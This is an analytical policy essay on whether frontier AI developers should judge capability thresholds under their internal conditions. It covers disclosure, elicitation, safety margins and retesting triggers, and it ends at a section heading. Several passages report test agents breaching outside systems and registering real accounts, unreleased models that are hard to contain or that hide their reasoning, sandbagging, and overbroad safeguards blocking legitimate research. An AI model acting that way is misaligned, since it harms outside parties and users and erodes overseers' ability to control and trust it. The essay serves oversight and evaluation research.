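Developers could also publish facts about their internal conditions without giving outsiders access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of facts to disclose about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

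One proposed figure is the share of the company's internal inference computing that goes to these models, averaged over the previous month. It would show a shift towards automated research, but not how much computing a typical task gets. Suppose two companies each run 10 billion tokens a day internally and both report a share of 60%. One could divide its 6 billion tokens among ten projects, giving each 600 million, while the other divides them among 6,000 small jobs, giving each 1 million.

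The definition of the share is also unclear. Charnock and colleagues describe it at one point as the split between internally deployed and public models, but by their definition a public model can also be internally deployed. A developer whose researchers rely on a released model could therefore report either a high or a low share. Separate figures for released and unreleased models would remove the ambiguity and help outsiders distinguish a better model from heavier use of the same one.

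Under the more direct proposal on run length, developers would state whether their models generally work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Even a rough answer would be useful, but a company with thousands of short runs and a few that last a week could truthfully answer "minutes". As with token budgets, outsiders would learn more from the figure for the longest 1% of runs than from the typical figure.

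Developers would also describe how their internal models differ from public ones, such as a sudden improvement in hacking, and report scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research. These disclosures would help outsiders estimate the gap between the models, as long as the developer compared them under equal conditions. Other questions cover what tasks the models do, who has access to them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

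The list has no question about the scaffold, the token budget per task or the number of agents working together. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long internal models' tasks would take, but gave this a lower priority than how much autonomy the models have. They say the list is not exhaustive and will need updating. They also select four disclosures that would bring large benefits with little burden on companies. These include the differences from public models and the share of training changes that experts review, but not run length or the share of computing. An evaluator trying to reproduce internal conditions would probably choose different disclosures.

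They recommend a separate report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A section in each system card would be easier to write, but it could leave out work unrelated to the model being released.

### Secrecy and racing

Developers have commercial reasons to keep these facts private. A change in how a developer divides its computing could reveal that it has started training a new model, and a description of what its agents do could give competitors ideas. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries or normalised figures, and giving sensitive details to auditors and regulators. For example, a developer could set its first month's internal token use at 100 and report later months on the same scale. A figure of 250 would then show outsiders that use had risen to two and a half times its first-month level, without revealing the number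 of tokens.

Summaries don't fully answer the worry about racing. If a developer reports that much more of its computing now goes to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same, and the normalised figure would alarm them as much as the original. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could happen, and they recommend confidential reports to regulators or to third parties bound by non-disclosure agreements for information that might make racing worse. They think the remaining risk is minimal and that better oversight outweighs it.

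Confidential reporting works reasonably well for regulators, but everyone else has to rely on whoever read the report. Anthropic's redactions in the autumn show how much a developer can withhold on grounds of confidentiality. Secrecy is also easier to justify for some facts than others. A description of a successful training method could save a competitor months of work, but knowing how long an agent usually runs would save it very little.

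Disclosure may also embarrass a company. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't entirely prevent this, and that a duty to publish might discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. They reply that finding a problem early is in the developer's interest, because it may otherwise lead to a serious incident.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record and could be discovered later. This argument is more convincing for a claim about an incident, which a journalist or an employee might expose, than for an average run length, which no one could disprove without the company's logs. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's access to internal models as one way to verify such claims.

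### What developers already publish

Charnock and colleagues argue that parts of their proposal would only slightly extend what companies already do. Developers routinely publish scores on software and research benchmarks when they release a model, and Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview while it was still unreleased. Anthropic has also said that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of development. OpenAI has disclosed that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex models, and has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

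These statements cover benchmark scores, kinds of use and some safeguards. Charnock and colleagues give no example of a developer publishing the share of its inference computing that goes to internal models, or how long those models usually run without a person steering them. Anthropic tracks the growth of its training computing and has published its staff's estimates of their own productivity, so it collects broadly similar figures. Logs of internal agent use would probably contain most of the data a company needs to report run length.

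## Should threshold determinations be made under internal conditions?

The case for testing under internal conditions rests on four premises:

1. A capability threshold exists to warn of a particular harm.
2. The danger depends on what the model can do in the place where the harm would arise.
3. Some of these harms would arise inside the developer.
4. A model may be able to do more inside the developer than it does in a test under weaker conditions.

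If all four are true, a developer should judge the thresholds for those harms by what the model can do under internal conditions. The argument doesn't cover harms that arise elsewhere, as the earlier notation makes clear. For any harm, list the people or AI agents a who could cause it, and write c(a) for the conditions under which each would use model m. The ability that matters is the highest score among them:

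max over a of S(m, c(a))

Internal conditions affect this figure only if somebody on the list has them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. A critic could object to the second that a threshold should describe the weights alone, since they are what a company trains, releases and might have stolen. But weights do nothing until someone runs them in a particular set-up. Stix and colleagues count a model's prompts and the databases it can search as part of an AI system, because these strongly influence what the system can do.

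METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for the third premise. Cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

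The fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody has published a measurement of the conditions gap for AI research. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay about outside safety researchers, lists five reasons why they may get less from AI than a developer's staff do. Two belong to the model gap (some models are never released, and others are released late), and three belong to the conditions gap (safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation techniques such as fine-tuning). The author expects elicitation to matter least, since developers have presumably tuned the internal model for their own work and most of the benefit should carry over to other tasks.

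That is a reasonable guess about outsiders who get the internal model, but it doesn't cover access to private code or a research cluster, and it isn't a reason to trust a test with a plain scaffold. If the conditions gap turns out to be small, repeated testing under internal conditions would waste money. But a developer can find out only by testing the same model under both sets of conditions at least once.

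The choice of conditions also changes the decision only for models near the threshold. Let T be the threshold, s the score under release conditions and g the conditions gap. The two tests disagree only if:

s < T ≤ s + g

If the threshold is 70 and models score 10 points higher under internal conditions than under release conditions, the two tests would disagree about models that score from 60 up to just under 70 under release conditions. If new models gain 5 points a month, the test under release conditions would detect the crossing two months late. That delay might be harmless if crossing the threshold only requires another report, but it is serious if staff spend those two months automating research with a model above the threshold.

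Test conditions don't strictly have to match internal conditions, because a developer that knew g could test under release conditions and add g as a safety margin. But no developer has shown that it knows g for AI research.

### Which threats fit the argument

The case for testing under internal conditions is strongest for automated research, because the developer is the user. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026, and a true automated researcher by March 2028. No customer has a comparable set-up, so a test with a customer's tools and budget would reveal little about what such a system can do.

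Released models may also refuse the work. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* complained that Claude Fable's safeguards blocked AI research. One commenter, who develops evaluation methods at METR, wrote that having to work under the safeguards all the time "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D".

The case for testing under internal conditions is almost as strong for harm by internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers often let models work with high autonomy, reach sensitive systems, and take actions that affect the company's infrastructure or future models. An agent without permission to change training code can't sabotage it unless it first finds a way around the restriction. A tester therefore needs to know an agent's real permissions to learn how much damage it could do.

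A test under internal conditions could include the company's defences or leave them out. Running agents without a monitor shows what they could do, and adding the monitor shows whether the company would catch them misbehaving. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires the result without the monitor, while deciding on safeguards requires both results. METR warns that agents could misbehave during training, so a test of the finished model may come too late.

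Internal conditions are only partly relevant to misuse by staff. An employee might have a model without refusals, a large budget and a system for running many agents, all of which would help in an attack on a computer network, but the company's training code would be little help in making a pathogen. A test for staff misuse should therefore copy the safeguard settings, budgets and agent tools that employees can get, but can usually leave out the experiment records. Employees' access may also vary. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to internal systems, and a company that adopted them could test the conditions in each tier.

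Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't automatically get the developer's internal conditions. The thief can remove the refusals, but has to supply the computers and probably the scaffold. A criminal group might have a much weaker set-up than the developer's staff, while a government might have a stronger one for some purposes, such as hacking. Internal conditions are a convenient approximation of a thief's set-up, but the better test would reproduce the set-up of the most capable thief that the developer's security might fail to stop.

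The risk of theft also affects when to test. METR points out that a company can end the risks from customers or its own staff using a model by stopping that use. But the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights and its security is weak, even if nobody uses the model.

Internal conditions are the weakest fit for an unskilled customer, who has no cluster, private code or team of engineers. METR agrees that testing before release makes sense for malicious customers. For those tests, developers should still switch off any safeguards that a determined novice could get around. Beyond that, results under internal conditions reflect abilities the unskilled customer lacks, and are at most an early sign of what customers may be able to do once a better scaffold reaches the market.

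| Threat | Conditions the test should copy | Fit with internal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | The developer's scaffold, budget, code, records and computing cluster | Strong |
| Harm by internal agents | The same, with the agents' real permissions | Strong |
| Misuse by staff | Staff safeguard settings, budgets and agent tools | Partial |
| Misuse by thieves | No safeguards, and the thief's own computing and scaffold | Partial |
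| Misuse by an unskilled customer | The product, without safeguards a novice could bypass | Weak |

### Internal set-ups keep changing

Engineers may change an internal scaffold every week, so a test could be out of date before the company finishes writing it up. This is a much bigger problem for a finding that a model is below a threshold than for a finding that it has crossed one. If agents complete a dangerous task with June's scaffold, improvements to the scaffold in July are unlikely to remove that ability.

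Testing under release conditions doesn't avoid the problem of constant change. If a developer tested a customer's set-up in January, it would know even less about its internal set-up in June than if it had tested its internal set-up in January. Such change is a good reason to put an expiry date on "below the threshold" findings and to repeat part of the test when the set-up improves, but it doesn't justify testing a weaker set-up.

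### Scores stop being comparable

If one company's model scores 55 on a research test and another's scores 70, each under its own developer's internal conditions, an outsider can't tell whether the second company has a better model, a better scaffold or more computing power.

A threshold determination doesn't require this comparison, because it concerns what a particular model can do at a particular company. Companies with different workflows could correctly reach different determinations about the same model weights.

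Regulators want to know whether one company is judging itself more leniently than another, and a separate test under shared conditions can help them compare. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that developers report general capability using hard benchmarks, a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or alternatives they can run in-house. If both companies in the example scored 50 on the same test with the same scaffold and budget, the 15-point difference under internal conditions would probably come mostly from their set-ups.

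Developers would also lose less comparability than it seems, because there is hardly an established scale for measuring harm by internal agents. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

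### Full tests take time and money

A serious test under internal conditions could occupy expensive chips for days and delay work the company wants to start. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal deployment lasted 24 hours. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, it included checks for sandbagging on the tests for dangerous abilities. A research project that takes agents several days can't fit into a 24-hour review.

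The delay could still be tolerable. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and a five-day test before they started using it would have taken up about 12% of that time. The computing could be a far greater burden than the delay, especially if the test involved large training runs, and a developer would not want to repeat the test for every minor version.

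Developers wouldn't have to run a full test on every model. Given the inequality above, a developer has grounds to skip one when a model is so far below the threshold that no plausible gap between release and internal conditions could make up the difference. A model that has clearly crossed the threshold under release conditions doesn't need a full test either. Cost is therefore a good reason to limit full tests to models near a threshold and to look for cheaper designs.

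### Safeguards could fall on the wrong people

Internal testing could also burden customers. If a developer finds that its agents can automate research on its own cluster and responds by adding filters to its public product, customers lose useful capabilities because of research they could not have automated themselves.

Overly broad safeguards have already caused problems. A researcher at Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in a comment on *Model access for third-parties* that Fable had often blocked strategy work such as reviewing documents. Another commenter reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge obstacle to research on controlling AI systems, which might help developers contain their own agents.

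For automated research, safeguards should apply where the model has the capability. If a model crosses the threshold on the developer's cluster, the developer could strengthen security, increase monitoring and limit what internal agents may change, without changing the public product. Customers might also need restrictions if a well-funded one could build a similar system, but the developer would have to show this separately.

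The objection is much stronger for biological weapons. Those thresholds often concern what a novice could do, and filters on the public product are a natural response to crossing one. If a model could guide a novice only with the help of a thousand agents and a specialist who checked the results, that would not show what an ordinary novice could do. Treating it as if it did could restrict legitimate biology for no benefit. For these thresholds, the objection is enough to reject a general rule that developers must test under internal conditions.

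### Developers could describe their conditions narrowly

A developer that must add costly safeguards after a high score has a reason to avoid finding one. It could test with a small budget and stop early, or choose a convenient definition of "internal". For example, most staff might use a standard coding tool while ten researchers use an experimental system with thousands of agents. If the developer counts only the standard tool as its internal set-up, it can truthfully report testing under internal conditions without testing the experimental system, which matters most.

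Developers have the same incentive when they test under release conditions, but those tests are easier to check. Anyone can pay for a released model, give it more tokens and show that the developer underestimated it. An outsider can't do this with a private scaffold. Basing the decision on tests under internal conditions therefore makes the tests more relevant but leaves the public more dependent on the company's honesty.

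Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely" about safety. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also thought the evaluations developers publish before a release may not have represented where they actually used the model. His remarks support both the case for testing under internal conditions and the objection to letting companies do that testing alone.

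Outside evaluators could help if a developer gave them the details in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for sensitive facts. But evaluators don't always get suitable access even to the model. One commenter under *Model access for third-parties* wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to a version of Fable without its strict filters on AI research. The commenter from METR said that METR's reports always state which version it tested. If poor access left METR unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe, the commenter expected METR to tell the government.

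It helps if the company states publicly which version of the model it tested, but the statement should also cover the scaffold, budget, run length and tools. It should identify the strongest set-up that any group of staff uses, not just the most common one. Without outside checks, readers should treat a finding that the model is below the threshold as the company's own opinion. A finding that the model has crossed the threshold is more believable, because the company has little reason to invent a result that makes its work harder.

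### Strong tests can do harm

In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems several times. In the best-known case, the breach of Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it had intentionally left deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Gioino reports that they ran without the safety monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on public versions.

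Outside testers had incidents too. In August, OpenAI (2026) described an AISI test in which agents were meant to attack a simulated network. AISI had disabled the filters on hacking and given the agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had, for example, registered accounts with real outside services. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

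Realism contributed to that incident, because a sealed network would have prevented contact with outside services. AISI also identified unclear instructions as a possible cause, because nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet. A separate incident at the security company Irregular resulted from a misconfiguration. Irregular meant to isolate its test from the internet but failed to, and a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Better isolation would have prevented the attack without making the test less demanding.

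Testers can often recreate the conditions that make a model more capable without connecting it to the outside world. An isolated test can still include a strong scaffold, a large token budget and a copy of the company's code. In August OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards for outside tests, how it isolates and monitors those tests, and when to stop them.

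Isolation can lower a model's score on some tests. A hacking agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed, and a research agent that can't use the real cluster can't run the largest experiments. In the hacking test, a developer should often accept the lower score and allow a wider safety margin, because measuring an ability precisely doesn't justify attacking real companies.

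When staff are about to give an agent the same tools for everyday work, however, a closely supervised trial adds little to the danger of what the developer already plans to do, and it may catch a problem before hundreds of people rely on the agent. A developer that considers the set-up too dangerous for such a trial shouldn't give it to its staff.

### Closing the gap instead

Some people would reduce the difference between developers' and the public's access to models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) builds on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require public access during the wait, so that no model could help build its successor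 until customers had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

Brinton would restrict developers to publicly released models for their internal research. He thinks this would make progress more visible and the race between developers less intense, without badly reducing their revenue or ending the United States' lead over China. However, he doesn't think it would slow development enough on its own.

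Both proposals respond to a plausible fear that the model gap will grow. Patel argues that public release takes a lot of work, such as building filters and training models for skills that don't help AI research, and that this work will seem less worthwhile as developers come to care more about improving their own models than about sales. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

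The same delay also matters more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model. When the best internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold, an AI three months older speeds it up only ninefold, and one six months older 3.3-fold. These are projections about systems that don't exist yet, but they show why someone might prefer to close the model gap rather than just measure it.

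The proposals would leave most of the conditions gap in place. Under Brinton's rule, researchers would use a released model R, so the difference between them and customers would be S(R, internal) − S(R, release). Under Patel's, customers might even have a newer model than researchers could use to build the next one. Under either rule, researchers would still have the developer's code, experiment records and cluster, and could run far more agents than most customers could afford.

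Patel's plan allows different safeguards for internal and public use. Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research as long as the more restricted Fable was available to the public. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for released models to refuse frontier machine learning research, so that rivals can't use them to catch up. In that case, 90 days of public use would provide much evidence about jailbreaks and everyday reliability, but very little about how well the model automates research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds the proposal convincing, doubts that a trouble-free public release would show that a model is safe to use for improving AI.

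Either rule would also need a definition of "the same model", because staff can keep fine-tuning a model after its release. If every internal change counted as a new model, ordinary maintenance might require another public release, but if no change did, the research version could become far more capable than the public one while keeping the same name.

### Models that may be unsafe to release

The proposals also assume that companies can safely release their best models. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many staff no longer believe this. More than two dozen sources told Axios about debates over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Forcing the public release of a model that staff consider unsafe could cause the harm that a threshold is supposed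 to prevent.

Patel replies that a developer that can't control a model well enough to release it publicly certainly shouldn't use it to build a more powerful one. In his view, a developer must solve the problems of safe release, and others, before trusting a model to build its successor. He argues that if a developer's monitors can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon, the developer can't trust them to catch agents poisoning the training data either.

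This argument is convincing when the worry is that the model itself will deceive or escape its operators, but less so when the worry is misuse. Reliable instruction-following might make a model dangerous in public, because somebody could trick it into helping with a weapon, but the same model might work safely for a small, carefully chosen staff. A developer could also have filters that withstand thousands of hostile customers without having monitors that detect sabotage by an agent, or the reverse.

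The sources Mills quotes talk mostly about control, saying that the most advanced models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests and that some had hidden their reasoning. For models like that, Patel has the better argument, which is that the danger isn't a reason to use them more freely inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

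If developers do keep such models to themselves, the public will not be able to learn about them from experience, so a test under internal conditions becomes more important. If lawmakers adopt Patel's rule, the test is still worthwhile, because developers could run it during the 90 days before research use begins. The law would need an exception for this testing, since finding out whether a model can do AI research requires letting it do some.

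### Where the proposal holds

Despite these objections, a developer should use internal conditions to decide whether a model has reached the threshold for automated research, and should also publish results from tests under shared conditions. Changes to the internal set-up limit how long a finding remains valid, and the cost of testing is a reason to run the full test on fewer models. The developer's incentives limit how far outsiders should trust the result, which is a serious weakness while few of them can see the set-up. Evidence from a customer's set-up would be easier to check, but only because it concerns a different situation.

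The same applies to harm by internal agents, although the danger of the test itself limits testing more here. Agents should have realistic tools and permissions but work on copies of sensitive systems wherever possible. Where a copy is inadequate, the company should grant the real permissions gradually and under close supervision.

When testing for misuse by staff or thieves, especially for hacking, the developer should copy only the parts of its internal set-up that they could plausibly get. Always requiring full internal conditions would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, such as when the likely thief is a government with better hacking tools than the developer's.

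The proposal does not work for weapons thresholds that concern an unskilled customer. For these, the developer should test what such a person could do after getting past the safeguards. If the developer also worries that an expert employee could use an internal model to design a weapon, it should set a separate threshold for that, with safeguards that apply to staff.

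## How could a threshold assessment under internal conditions be carried out?

A developer could test a model with the set-up its staff use, or with the strongest set-up it can build. It could also test under standard conditions and add a safety margin, or measure ability at several budgets and use the resulting curve to estimate ability at the internal budget.

### Copying the set-up staff use

To reproduce its internal conditions, the developer would record the scaffold, token budget, run length, tools, permissions and safeguard settings that staff have, and save a fixed copy of that setup. It would then run agents in the copy on research tasks whose results it already knows. Because teams work in different ways, the setup should match the heaviest use rather than typical use.

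If agents can search the company's private records of past experiments, they may find the solution to a test problem instead of working it out. The developer would have to remove the records that contain such solutions and leave the rest.

The main weakness is that the set-up was built for the previous model. Engineers tuned the scaffold to that model, and the budgets reflect how much computing it could use. A new model tested on its first day would therefore run with its predecessor's software, and a month later staff may have learned to get much more out of it.

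### Building the strongest set-up

METR (2024) describes this approach in its guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers give the model the best scaffold and tools available. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the highest-scoring one. They improve the set-up on practice tasks and then measure the model on separate tasks, because tuning a scaffold to particular tasks would inflate the model's scores on them.

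After each round of practice, testers read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause. Refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions are weak evidence about ability, so testers fix them, even during the final test. A mistake about a difficult technical concept looks more like a real limit, so testers try to overcome it in practice but count it as a failure in the final test. Some habits are useful on one task but harmful on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers can either correct these habits as they arise or try seriously to fix them in practice and then count any failures that remain.

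The guidelines also say when to stop. Testers must first fix every failure unrelated to ability and address all other major causes of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests having a second team try to improve it anyway. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

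The main weakness is that "strongest" has no natural limit, so the work can become very expensive and still miss a technique that staff discover later. Goemans and colleagues suggest the more manageable target of measuring what someone could get out of the model with given resources and time. For automated research, a developer might ask what twenty of its own engineers could achieve with the model in three months. Even this test could put a model over a threshold because of a set-up that nobody at the company uses.

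### Adding a margin to a standard test

A developer could instead give every model the same fairly cheap test and allow for what the test misses. In an example protocol from METR (2024) for judging autonomous abilities, the developer measures a score, adjusts it for the effect of further elicitation or training, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. The developer can set separate thresholds for keeping the model's weights, using the model internally, releasing it and building a more powerful version.

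Under the protocol, testers should let the model spend at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. For an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, that minimum is $1,600.

It also includes a rule for chance variation. Suppose the developer's case for safety depends on being 95% confident that the model is below the threshold. If the 95% interval around the score includes the threshold, the developer must either repeat the tests until the interval lies below the threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above it.

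The main weakness is that the margin depends on the size of the conditions gap, which nobody has published for AI research.

### Reading a curve at the internal budget

AISI recommends reporting a model's ability as a curve over computing budgets, because a single score doesn't show how much computing the model had. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The developer reads the curve at the budget its staff use. If staff later use a larger budget that the curve also covers, the developer can read the score for that budget without repeating the test.

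For research tasks, the curve has to extend to very large token budgets. In AISI's data on hacking and software, agents need millions of tokens for work that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work, so a curve that stops at 100 million tokens would provide little information about week-long projects. AISI is working on identifying "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs with small ones.

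The main weakness is that the curve covers only the budget. A better scaffold or access to private code can raise the whole curve or make it steeper, and the developer would need new runs to find out which.

Combining the approaches would avoid some of these problems. The developer could draw the curve with its staff's own scaffold, extend the curve well past the budgets staff use now, and keep a margin only for improvements it expects before the next test.

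### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a threshold at 50% success on a set of research tasks. With a plain scaffold, its model scores 35% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 45% with 10 million and 55% with 100 million. Staff use up to 30 million tokens per task, and their scaffold adds 5 percentage points.

Each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 points, so the developer can estimate the score at 30 million tokens by interpolating on a logarithmic scale:

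45 + 10 × log₁₀(30 ÷ 10) = 45 + 10 × 0.477 ≈ 49.8

| Budget in tokens | Scaffold | Score | Compared with the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Plain | 35% | Below |
| 10 million | Plain | 45% | Below |
| 30 million | Plain | 49.8% | Just below |
| 30 million | Staff's own | 54.8% | Above |
| 100 million | Plain | 55% | Above |
| 100 million | Staff's own, if it still adds 5 points | 60% | Above |

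A developer that tested only at 1 million tokens would find the model 15 points below the threshold, although it would score almost 5 points above the threshold under the conditions its staff were using. This test would have needed a margin of 19.8 points, 14.8 for the token budget and 5 for the scaffold. Any model that scored 30.2% or more on it would then count as above the threshold.

Now suppose the developer knows only that the scaffold adds between 0 and 10 points. The model's score under internal conditions would then lie between 49.8% and 59.8%. A gain of only about 0.2 points would take the model over the threshold, so the developer can be fairly confident that the model crosses it without knowing the gain precisely.

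A model 5 points weaker at every budget would score between 44.8% and 54.8%, depending on how much the staff's scaffold adds. It would cross the threshold only if that scaffold added at least 5.2 points. More runs with the plain scaffold wouldn't show whether it does, so the developer would have to test the staff's scaffold.

It could instead choose a margin wide enough for the largest possible gain, 24.8 points. Every model that scored at least 25.2% on the small test would then count as above the threshold. If the scaffold turned out to add nothing, some of those models would score as little as 40% under internal conditions, so not measuring the scaffold would lead to many false alarms.

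Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance variation, but it can't correct for the wrong conditions. If the developer gave the model 100 tasks five times each at 1 million tokens, the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 39%. More attempts would narrow that interval, but the result still wouldn't reflect how the developer's staff use the model.

At 30 million tokens with the plain scaffold, the interval would run from about 45% to 54%. Because it includes 50%, METR's rule would require the developer to run more tests or find that the model is above the threshold. Showing that 49.8% is really below 50% would take roughly 200,000 attempts, so in practice the developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold. Using the staff's budget, even without their scaffold, would have been enough to change the decision.

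### How wide the margin should be

Evaluators and developers agree on the need for a margin, but their published guidance gives no general figure for its size. The Frontier Model Forum advises leaving "buffer room" for better techniques. It suggests that testers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier assessments when a new model is only a small improvement, but that a large jump in ability may call for new experiments. In its protocol, METR tells developers to allow for anything that could raise the score between the test and the action they plan to take. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework only 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements, and wanted more detail on how the developer ensured that its safety buffer was large enough.

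Another option is to build the margin into the threshold. In a template that METR wrote for developers behind the frontier, the threshold scores are deliberately low, and testers try several scaffolds. This is simpler to apply, but somebody still has to decide how low the scores should be.

METR's protocol contains one definite number, a time horizon of one hour. In 2024 METR thought a model below that was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. Today's leading models are far past one hour, so the figure no longer helps. But a margin in task length has an advantage over one in percentage points, because the meaning of 5 points depends on which tasks are in the set.

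The protocol sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then:

H = 4^L ÷ 60

A model that always succeeds at the lowest three levels and half the time at the fourth has L = 3.5 and a horizon of about 2.1 hours. If a better scaffold raised L to 4.5, the horizon would be about 8.5 hours. A margin of one level therefore always covers a fourfold increase in task length. METR had not checked that equal steps on this scale mean equal increases in ability, and Fithian's later analysis of time horizons suggests that they don't.

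A developer could base the margin on measurements, rather than judgement, by testing several earlier models under both standard and internal conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap was 10 points for one model, 13 for the next and 16 for the latest. The average is 13, but the trend suggests about 19 for the next model. Using the trend is safer because AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets. If the developer also expects its scaffold to add 1 point a month and plans to test again in three months, the margin should be about 22 points.

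Some parts of this margin would be more certain than others. Goemans and colleagues consider gains from larger budgets easier to forecast than gains from scaffolds, because researchers have begun to find regular patterns in the gains from budgets. The assessment would also need more than a small set of tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a few badly chosen tasks could make the gap appear to shrink when it was growing.

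METR's elicitation guidelines suggest checking later whether the margin was wide enough by comparing the model's projected performance with its actual performance. A developer that did this for each model would soon know whether its margins were consistently too narrow.

### Keeping a determination current

A finding that a model is below a threshold should come with a list of the changes that would make the finding out of date. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the law should require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Under that rule, new models would be assessed early, but giving an old model a better scaffold would not trigger a new assessment.

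Goemans and colleagues propose extra review when a company deploys a model with extended reasoning. They also suggest testing new scaffolds that unlock unexpected abilities and reassessing models when outsiders find better techniques, which developers could spot by watching public leaderboards for AI agents. The table lists triggers based on these ideas that a developer could adopt for its internal set-up.

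| Change | When to test again |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | It beats the tested version on practice tasks by more than a preset share of the distance to the threshold |
| Budget or run length | The largest real runs exceed the largest tested ones |
| Tools | A new tool removes a cause of failure that testers recorded |
| Permissions | Agents may now launch training runs, change training code or act without approval |
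| Time | The finding reaches its expiry date |

The closer a model is to the threshold, the more sensitive the triggers should be. On the invented curve, doubling the token budget adds 3 points. A model that scores 6 points below the threshold under internal conditions would therefore reach it if staff used four times as many tokens. A model 1 point below would reach it with an increase of about 26%.

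Developers should compare each changed set-up with the one they last tested in full, not with last week's version. Otherwise ten improvements of 1 point each could all be made without a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers may set a fixed period after which they carry out a fuller assessment, however far a model seems to be from the threshold. This would also catch a slow build-up of small changes.

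Testers can use their notes on past failures to decide whether a new tool calls for another test. If agents failed mainly because they couldn't check an idea on a larger model, access to the computing cluster could change the result, but a better web browser probably wouldn't. New permissions call for a test even if scores stay the same, because they let an agent do more damage with the same ability.

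A developer could tell from logs of real use when staff go beyond the tested conditions. For each run, it would need to record the model and scaffold versions, the tokens and hours used, the tools and permissions, and each time a person stepped in. It should also group runs by project, because a project that runs 1,000 agents with 1 million tokens each uses a billion tokens in total, even though no single run looks unusual.

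Suppose the developer in the example tested up to 30 million tokens, and its logs later show that a few teams regularly use 100 million. Its finding no longer covers what those teams do. The logs can also show that a finding was wrong. If testers concluded that agents couldn't complete a certain kind of project and the logs contain three completed ones, the developer knows without another benchmark that the test missed something. A lack of completed projects in the logs is weaker evidence that agents can't complete them, because staff may never have given agents the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability.

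The median OpenAI researcher's output tokens rose 50-fold, which suggests that past logs are a poor guide to how many tokens staff will use next. If each task used five times as many tokens as before, a model on the invented curve would gain 7 points. A developer should therefore test with token budgets well above the largest in its logs.

The people who read the logs should not be the engineers whose work a new test would delay. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers already keep their assessment and development teams separate. Some also write down their methods and scoring rules before a test begins. Doing so here would make it harder to redefine "internal conditions" after seeing a high score. METR's protocol similarly warns that a developer under pressure could design new tests to produce the result it wants.

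### What fits in fourteen days

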